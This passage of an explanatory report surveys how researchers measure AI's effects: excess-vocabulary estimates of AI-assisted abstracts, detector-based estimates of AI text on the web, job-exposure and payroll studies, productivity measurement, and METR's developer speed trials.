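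Counting abstracts that contain any of several such words raises the lower bound. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "additionally" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts were written with AI help. The bound was above 40% for some groups of papers.

The researchers also applied the method to earlier years to see how much vocabulary normally changes. From 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess of more than one point. The pandemic then brought a surge of words such as "lockdown", mostly nouns related to the pandemic itself. The surge in 2024 was larger and consisted almost entirely of style words, mainly verbs and adjectives, which a new research topic would not easily explain.

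### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in their sample contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points. But if people would have used "these" in a third of abstracts anyway, an AI system that put it in every abstract would add it to only two-thirds of those it worked on. The bound therefore becomes:

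(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%

No AI system uses "these" in every abstract, so the true share is higher still. The researchers therefore chose sets of words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. The bound should then be close to the true share, and they treat it as an estimate.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
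| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

These figures include any detectable AI help, even light editing, so 89% is not the share of text that AI wrote. A long paper also has more places to use AI than a short abstract. The December estimate was 40% for random 255-word passages from the full papers.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two points. However, the simulation took the human word frequencies as known, so it did not test the riskiest step, projecting those frequencies forward from 2018–2022. Errors in that projection matter more when the expected share is high. Suppose 80% of papers are projected to contain at least one word from a set, and 96% do. The estimate is (96 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 80%. If changes in people's own writing had raised the expected share to 88%, the estimate would be (96 − 88)/(100 − 88), or 67%.

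People's own writing may well be changing. Some may pick up words from chatbots, which would make AI use look more common than it is, while others avoid words like "delve" because they look like AI, which makes it look less common. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be smaller than the effect of AI editing. They are somewhat reassured by a publisher's survey in mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a study of excess vocabulary, cites the more basic objection that changes in vocabulary are not a calibrated measure of AI use.

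Models' style also changes, so the 2024 word list is best at detecting the models people used then. Pew Research Center's data on web pages suggest that such lists are already becoming less useful. The use of 27 words typical of AI fell by about 8% between the last two half-yearly averages, even though a detection program flagged a growing share of pages.

Old abstracts preserve the baseline for word frequencies, so researchers can build a new word list each year and look up how common any word used to be. But they can't recover how people would be writing in 2026 if chatbots did not exist, and the projection from 2022 becomes a less reliable estimate of that each year.

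### How much of the web AI has written

To estimate how much text on the web as a whole is AI-generated, most researchers use detectors, which are programs built to recognize AI text. The main estimates look contradictory, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What it counts | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
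| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web roughly once a month. The AI-generated share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 29.5% on .com pages in August 2026 but about 6% on .gov and .edu pages. It was more than twice as high on rarely linked sites as on the most prominent ones.

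For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots in the same archive. Their estimate for recent pages (35%) is less certain than their estimate for all pages (10%), because Pew could find a publication date for only 10–15% of pages, and those are not a random subset.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled the Internet Archive, using the earliest saved copy of each page. They took at most one page from each site, so a dog-walking business counted as much as a national newspaper. If AI text is more common on obscure sites, as Visokay and colleagues found, this sampling method would raise the estimate above the share of new pages that AI wrote.

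The AI-written share of new pages and the AI-written share of all pages can also follow different trends. If AI wrote half of all new pages every year, its share of all pages would keep rising as old pages disappeared. Estimating what people come across requires the share of all pages, while the share of new pages is a better guide to how publishers are behaving now.

Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the AI share of English pages is more than three times Pew's, although both used the same archive and the same main detector. The two studies set the detector differently, and Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages and corrected for AI text that the detector missed. The correction alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Pew's setting would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages for both estimates to be right about the same pages. Until someone runs both methods on the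 same sample, the upward trend is much better established than the level.

### Old text as a reference standard

Text from before 2022 can be used to check the calibration of AI-text detectors, because almost none of it came from AI. Nearly every page that a detector flags is therefore a false positive. Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021. They had set it to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of real pages in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years, which confirms that the main detector's flags were errors.

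A study can correct for such errors with a simple formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate, the share of AI text that the detector catches, was about 72.5% for English text written entirely by AI. If the detector flags 30% of pages, the true share of AI pages is 25.5/68, or 37.5%, when the pages are English-only and 1.5/44, or about 3%, when they are bilingual. Visokay and colleagues applied the same principle in a more elaborate model with a second detector for pages containing English.

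Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. In the sample used by Dolezal and colleagues, which starts only in August 2022, the AI share was about zero until ChatGPT appeared. The false-positive rate also depends on which labels are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled an essay as AI-written, but the false-positive rate for one rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident labels.

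To measure how much AI writing a detector misses, researchers need text that they know came from AI, so they can't use old text. Much of the text in the available test collections came from 2023 models. If newer models had lowered the detection rate from 72.5% to 50%, the 30% of English-only pages in the example would imply a true share of 56% instead of 37.5%. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a change in the detection rate from a change in the amount of AI text. Researchers could reduce this problem by saving text from each major model when it comes out and testing every detector on it.

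None of these rates is enough to determine whether a particular author used AI. In October 2026, the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

### Archives with growing gaps

All these estimates depend on archives that outsiders can search, which have gaps. Common Crawl can't reach text inside apps, behind logins or on sites that block its crawler, so it misses most of the major social networks. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. Their 24% figure therefore doesn't cover individual posts and comments, which make up much of what people read online.

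More sites are now blocking archives, often because AI companies can collect text from the archived copies. Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from most of its pages in August 2025, and The New York Times has blocked the archive's crawlers too. The missing copies may leave historians without a record of the news, and they can also cause instrument drift. Suppose AI wrote 25 of the 100 pages in an archive. If publishers withdraw 20 pages that people wrote, the AI share rises from 25% to 31%, although nobody has written anything new. Visokay and colleagues weight their results to match the pages in the archive, but this weighting can't correct for pages the archive has lost.

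Some records are no longer updated. Wordfreq, a free dataset of word frequencies in dozens of languages, contains nothing later than 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in 2024 that she would not update it, because AI text had polluted the web and social networks had closed off their data. The dataset is still a good baseline for everyday language, but comparing it with language in 2026 will require building a matching sample from whatever sources remain open.

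### Social media data after CrowdTangle

Researchers have lost even more of their access to social media data. Twitter (now X) let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free until it ended free access in 2023. Meta's CrowdTangle showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to academic and nonprofit researchers who apply, which leaves out most newsrooms.

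Both closures came just as AI content was starting to spread. Researchers who saved data earlier still have a baseline, but many can't collect matching data to compare with it. Researchers outside the companies also had little opportunity to run the old tools alongside any new one for long enough to compare them properly.

The European Union has restored some access by law. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must give qualified researchers access to public data for studying serious risks to society in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request unpublished data. That could eventually include what a platform recommended and to whom, which CrowdTangle never showed. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

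The law is an improvement for European research, but it does not replace an open tool that anyone can check every day. Researchers have to apply for each project and show that it concerns risks in the EU, so a long data series would depend on repeated approvals. The law also cannot recover posts that users or platforms have since deleted.

### Trust was falling before chatbots

Public trust has a better baseline than social media does. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976. By 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the figure was 34%. In 2025 it was 28%, but a drop of six points in three years is not unusual for this series. Trust fell by eight points between 2015 and 2016, then recovered.

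The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford has surveyed news habits every year since 2012. In Britain, the share of people who said they could trust most news most of the time fell from 51% in 2015 to 34% in 2022. Across all surveyed countries, the share who sometimes or often avoided the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 38% in 2022. Most of the change came before advanced AI, so researchers who attribute low trust or news avoidance to AI need to account for the earlier trend.

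Average trust in news across the countries the Reuters Institute surveys was 44% in 2021, during the pandemic, and 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so whether it has fallen depends on the reference year. The steady figures since 2023 do not prove that AI is harmless, because trust might have recovered, or fallen further, without it. The surveys have no comparison group, and the same years brought wars, elections and changes in how social networks treat news.

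The meaning of survey questions may also be changing. Someone who gets a summary of the day's events from a chatbot may or may not count it when a pollster asks about "the news". The Reuters Institute began asking about chatbots as a weekly news source only in 2025, after people had started using them that way. Its surveys are online, so some answers could also be AI-generated.

Surveys of what people think AI has changed can't replace measurements of the change itself. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed US adults and found that 83% leaned toward agreeing that distinctive writing styles were disappearing from the internet as AI text spread. But when they compared web pages from 33 months, they found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either how similar the pages were in style or the rate of factual errors. The public may still be right, because the measure of style was crude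 and a modest effect could easily go undetected in 33 monthly data points.

Lai and colleagues argue that a baseline for trust should record both people's attitudes and the sources behind them. A survey could ask people how much they trust the news and which sources they used that week. Researchers could then see whether trust fell mainly among people who had switched to chatbots, though people who already distrusted the news may be the first to switch.

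Researchers can also look for signs of distrust in existing records, such as those of court cases. If fake videos make people doubt real ones, more defendants may claim that genuine recordings are fabricated, and more juries may believe them. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing acquittal rates from before and after generative AI in cases where the defense made that argument. Courts already have records of the earlier cases, so researchers can still build that baseline.

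## Baselines for jobs and the way people work

Work has a much better baseline than the information ecosystem does. The US government has surveyed households about employment since the 1940s, and payroll companies hold monthly records on millions of workers. But these records describe jobs, and AI often changes the tasks within a job before it changes the number of jobs.

In January 2025, 40 economists and statisticians met to discuss which data could show AI's economic effects. According to the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics' *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), household surveys usually record people's occupations but little about their employers, while most business surveys do the reverse.

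| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Household surveys | Employment, unemployment, hours, pay, occupation | Most facts about the employer; small groups, such as young programmers |
| Payroll records | Monthly headcount, base pay, age, job title | Firms that use another payroll company |
| Online vacancies | Jobs and skills that employers advertise | Whether anyone gets the job |
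| Employer surveys on AI | Whether a business uses AI | Which workers use it, and how much |
| Unemployment claims | People who lost a job and claimed benefits | People whom nobody hired in the first place |
| Task lists | What an occupation typically involves | What each worker does, and with which tools |

None of these records shows whether a person or an AI system did a particular task. AI may also make vacancies a less reliable indicator, because it can lead employers to advertise more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

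### From tasks to an exposure score

Researchers get around this gap by estimating each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or is already doing. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built one such measure at Anthropic, in four steps:

1. **Split occupations into tasks.** O*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks in about 800 occupations.
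2. **Rate what AI could do.** A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. These ratings come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues.
3. **Weight by observed use.** A task that AI could speed up counts only if people use Anthropic's Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task and half weight if Claude only helps a person do it.
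4. **Average over the working day.** Tasks that take more of a worker's time count for more.

Here is an invented example for an insurance clerk:

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Weight from observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Writing to customers | 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Checking claims against policies | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Meeting customers | 15% | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's exposure is 72.5% by the ratings alone (40 + 20 + half of 25). It is 50% by observed use (40 + half of 20), because few people use Claude to check claims. The gap can be much wider in real occupations. Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33% of it. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

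Both kinds of score can mislead. The ratings assume a model from early 2023 that could read only 2,000 words at a time. The usage data come from one company, so an occupation whose workers prefer another chatbot will score too low. Instrument drift can also distort the usage data. Anthropic (2026) changed how it samples conversations for its June report, and a change like that could alter an occupation's score even if nobody worked differently.

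Anyone who updates the scores should also keep the old ones. Suppose an occupation that was already shrinking takes up AI in 2027 and moves into the exposed group. Employment in that group would then look worse, although AI had nothing to do with the earlier decline. Researchers can avoid this by tracking the groups as they stood in 2026 alongside the updated ones.

### A measure built before large effects

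Massenkoff and McCrory wanted a method in place "before meaningful effects have emerged", so that later findings would be more reliable than explanations worked out afterwards. They matched their scores to the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure, as described in the second section.

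Their main outcome was unemployment, because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. A fall in vacancies is harder to interpret, since openings in a related occupation may offset it. They found that the unemployment gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the change was indistinguishable from zero.

This null result rules out a large effect but not a small one. The method could detect differences as small as about one percentage point. Unemployment among the most exposed workers was around 3%, so the method would have detected a doubling, like the one in the 2007–2009 recession, but could easily have missed a rise to 3.5%.

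Unemployment is also a poor indicator for people seeking their first job, because they have no previous occupation to place them in either group. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. From 2024, the rate held at about 2% a month for unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point for the most exposed. The barely statistically significant 14% drop described in the second section comes from this difference. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

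Anthropic has an interest in the subject. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the most vocal in warning that AI could disrupt the economy. Evidence of large job losses would support his warnings and make the company's product look powerful, while evidence of small losses might help it resist regulation. The null result at least does not support the warnings. Outsiders can repeat the comparison because the exposure scores and the government survey are public, but they can't check the conversations behind the scores. Checking is useful even when the work is honest. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected a chart of job starts that had the two groups' labels reversed, according to TechInformed.

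### Young workers in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger effect in their payroll study. Their August 2026 update follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms that use ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

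By the new headline measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. The 16% decline reported in the 2025 version isn't comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues no longer use that regression for their headline figure, and its results proved more sensitive to how they processed the data.

Several details are consistent with an effect of AI. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but did not lose or dismiss existing staff at a higher rate. Employment fell in jobs where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but a similar pattern did not appear where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

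The main reason for caution is that the effect looks much smaller in national data. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where a revision to the government survey's population weights explains part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that some young people found work at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few very small businesses.

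A Census Bureau study by Tucker (2026) also found less hiring of young people in exposed industries. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) points out that some of that trend may have begun before ChatGPT.

### How the starting date changes the answer

Exposed occupations did relatively well during the pandemic, so estimates of what has happened since depend heavily on the starting date. For workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give figures for employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth:

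| Starting point | Approximate change by mid-2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | −17 |
| Mid-2020, the pandemic peak | −30 |
| November 2022, ChatGPT's release | −18 |

An analyst who started from mid-2020 would attribute to AI a decline of about 13 points that only reversed the pandemic boom. November 2022 is a better starting point, because by then the exposed occupations were back near where they had been before the boom. Their decline continued for more than three years after that, which the end of the boom alone would not explain.

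Interest rates are another possible cause, since they began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimated decline at 18 points, but this test is weak because the sensitivity scores come from pre-2020 data and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against this explanation. The end of technology firms' hiring boom is not the main explanation either, because the decline persists when those firms are excluded.

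Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made the biggest difference, reducing the estimate from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, the estimate fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment removes an effect wrongly attributed to AI if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, it also removes part of AI's real effect. The payroll data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

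Even with a long baseline, measuring a change in employment requires assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implies. The estimate extends that trend about seven years past the data used to calculate it. If the trend overstates growth over those years by 100,000 jobs a year, nearly half the gap disappears. The researchers who made the estimate caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of it.

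### The view from the whole economy

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, describe their 2025 study, which looked for disruption across the entire US workforce. They measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and compared this with the periods when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI was steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs.

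The lab's update of October 14, 2026, again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method might miss a small effect, though it would detect a very large one. The Stanford payroll result is small enough for the Yale method to miss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. A 19% shortfall in that group comes to about 1% of all workers. Both studies could therefore be right, and the Yale result is still good evidence against the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment.

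Studies of graduates also reach different results partly because they measure different outcomes. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the most exposed majors had an initial employment rate 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Unemployment figures exclude graduates who settle for such jobs and those who have stopped looking for work. To account for the second group, Fairlie and Wu added people who said they wanted a job. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in the summer of 2026.

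### The state of official statistics

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The two figures can move in different directions because the jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and neither figure shows what part AI played.

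The household survey has become less reliable because its response rate fell from about 90% in 2013 to below 70% in 2025. A fall to 68% makes the random error about 15% larger and may also bias the results.

The survey has no data for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. Employers could report their October payrolls later from their records, but households could not reliably report weeks later what they had been doing. A measure like Massenkoff and McCrory's, which compares each person's job with the one they had a month earlier, loses its readings for both October and November, because there is no October data to compare with November's.

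The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Annual Business Survey in 2018, before ChatGPT was released, but has since changed their wording and the period they cover. In some years it asked about five specific technologies over the previous year, and in others about AI in general over three years, so the series is an inconsistent baseline. The bureau publishes results from its newer Business Trends and Outlook Survey about a month after collecting them.

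Surveys of employers and workers produce very different estimates of AI use. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that in December 2025, about 18% of firms said they had used AI in the past two weeks. In the last quarter of that year, nearly 26% of workers told the polling company Gallup that they used it daily or frequently during the week, and another 19% used it at least sometimes during the year.

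Estimates of AI use differ partly because some count firms and others count people. In 2021, only 4.8% of US businesses used AI, but 44.2% of those with at least 25,000 employees did. Workers may also use chatbots without telling their employers. Kertai (2026) argues in *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* that company data alone may therefore understate AI use, and recommends surveying workers too.

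By late 2026, several new measures were running:

- **Payroll data.** Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced a public dashboard of employment by age and AI exposure, which the lab updates monthly.
- **Unemployment claims.** Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, use state claims data to track job losses related to AI. Such data can show layoffs sooner than an annual survey, but they would miss most of the fall in hiring that the payroll study found.
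- **Users' own accounts.** Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April 2026 about how AI was changing their work. Its respondents already use AI, so they can't stand in for workers in general.

A bill in Congress would commission studies of AI's effect on the workforce, and a New York bill would require employers to report how they use AI and how it affects hiring. Kertai opposes new reporting requirements for businesses and prefers to expand existing surveys. Surveys can cover tasks and unofficial AI use that employers may not know about. But a legal requirement would reach firms that ignore surveys, and it could provide the adoption dates that researchers need to compare firms. Employers might still misreport the cause of job cuts, since few can say how many people they would have hired without AI.

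Data on tasks is the most urgent gap because tasks leave so few records. A survey could ask a sample of workers what tasks they did on their last working day, how long each took, and whether AI did it, helped or played no part. *Counting AI* recommends adding questions like these to labor force and time-use surveys. Such a survey could still record work before the change in trades that AI agents have not reached. Programming has already changed a great deal, but surveying programmers now would give later surveys something to compare with.

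### Why productivity figures can miss early effects

Productivity, the output from each hour of work, may not be a better indicator than employment. It should rise when AI lets people do more, but according to Brookings, the official figures could miss early gains or even show a fall.

The first problem is that firms spend heavily on adopting AI before they benefit from it. They prepare data, build software around a model and train staff, and statisticians compiling national accounts record much of this spending as an ordinary cost instead of an investment. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of services a year, and five of them spend one year setting up an AI system. The firm sells only $9.5 million of services that year, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. If statisticians counted the system as an investment worth $0.5 million, measured output would be unchanged.

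Suppose the five then return to their usual work, and the system helps the firm produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the true gain over the two years is 10%. Economists call this dip and later surge a J-curve. During the dip, a firm that is adopting AI successfully can look the same as one that is wasting its money.

Measuring prices can introduce another error. If a software company adds a useful AI feature without raising its price, customers get more for the same money. Statisticians should treat this as a price cut and raise their estimate of real output, but this is difficult for products that change every few months. Free services are even harder to count. When someone uses a free chatbot to plan a trip or fill in a tax form, the time they save doesn't appear in GDP. The national accounts can also miss harms, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks.

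Correcting the national accounts would take years, so *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index in the meantime. AI companies would report how many tokens their models process for each industry and region, converted to a common unit. The index would show how heavily people use AI as well as whether they use it. But if a new model uses more tokens to reason through the same questions, the index will rise even though people's use of AI hasn't changed. To correct for this, the companies would need to run old and new models on the same tasks.

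### Watching for a takeoff

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, which is designed to detect explosive growth, in which machines do most of the work and output grows ever faster. That is a much larger change than most labor studies measure. The tracker builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus and uses 12 indicators, including productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers.

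For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight line to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate how much the indicator would vary by chance if it had stayed at the line's 2010 value. A one-year average of the actual data counts as strong evidence of takeoff at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence from the 80th up to the 95th, neutral between the 20th and the 80th, and contradictory evidence at or below the 20th.

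By mid-2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, chance alone would produce about two mild readings and fewer than one strong one.

The two strong readings, for capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, are also less striking than they sound, because both shares were already rising before modern AI. The tracker compares them with a fixed 2010 level, so a share that had risen steadily by half a point a year since 1997 would now be eight points above its baseline. The researchers chose this rule because they regard a persistent trend as evidence too. A comparison with the earlier trend would be more useful for working out what AI has changed.

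Fixed rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or to pick out one dramatic indicator. But the tracker relies on the same national accounts that can miss early gains. The lab left out one of Nordhaus's indicators, productivity growth that the standard accounts don't capture, because regular estimates are hard to find. It plans to add such a measure. The tracker will therefore probably detect a takeoff only after it has begun, and a neutral reading is weak evidence of whether AI is changing particular jobs.

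## Measuring what people can do without AI

To find out what AI adds to people's work or takes from their skills, researchers need to know what the same people can do without it. This is getting harder to measure because people lose skills they stop practicing, and those who could still work without AI may no longer agree to, even for pay. METR, which also measures how long a task AI models can complete, ran into such refusals within months of its first trial.

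### Sixteen programmers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial, which METR ran using the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 participants were programmers who contribute to large public software projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

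Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether they could use AI on it. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was defined as:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

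An *S* of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. The raw averages gave an *S* of +34%, but the developers' forecasts showed that the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Nobody had expected that, including the people who did the work:

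| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI saved time, even after using it for hours. Researchers therefore need to measure how long people take without AI, rather than ask them how much slower they would be.

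Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

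### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so neither result shows a speed-up on its own.

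The change from +19% to −18% is more informative. If the errors in those two estimates were independent, the gap would be a little over two standard errors, which researchers usually accept as a real difference. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

METR's main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said that working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

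METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Time was also harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy.

### How withheld tasks hide the benefit

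Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. In the first year, AI cuts six of them to nine hours and the other four to two hours. The developer doesn't want to do those four without AI, so she submits only the six. A year later, better AI cuts seven of the ten to two hours, and she submits only the remaining three.

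| | Tasks submitted | Tasks withheld | True time saved | Time saved in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 6 | 4 | 38% | 10% |
| Second year | 3 | 7 | 59% | 10% |

The experiment produces the same result both times, even though AI became far more useful. This is a form of instrument drift, and it gets worse as AI improves.

At least one participant in the 2025 trial also withheld tasks. He writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Some of the original 19% slowdown may reflect which tasks developers chose to submit. If withholding then became more common, as METR believes, comparing the two experiments would understate how much AI's effect had changed.

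### What METR tried next

METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to join, and the experiment would need a larger sample. Paying more for a shorter, more intensive experiment might persuade some of them. The cost of these experiments will probably keep rising, since developers will give up more for each hour they work without AI.

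Surveys are cheaper to run. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped, such as a polished dashboard.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. METR wants to survey the same people again so it can compare their forecast for March 2027 (2.5 times the value) with what they report that month.

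The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR suggests attaching real consequences to such questions by taking away some respondents' access. That would give a better idea of what AI is worth to people, and researchers could measure how those respondents work without AI during the month.

Researchers can use records of AI use to estimate how long work would take without AI, so nobody has to stop using it. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to a factor of 13. Epoch AI used a similar method on the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex and treats its result as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something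 different.

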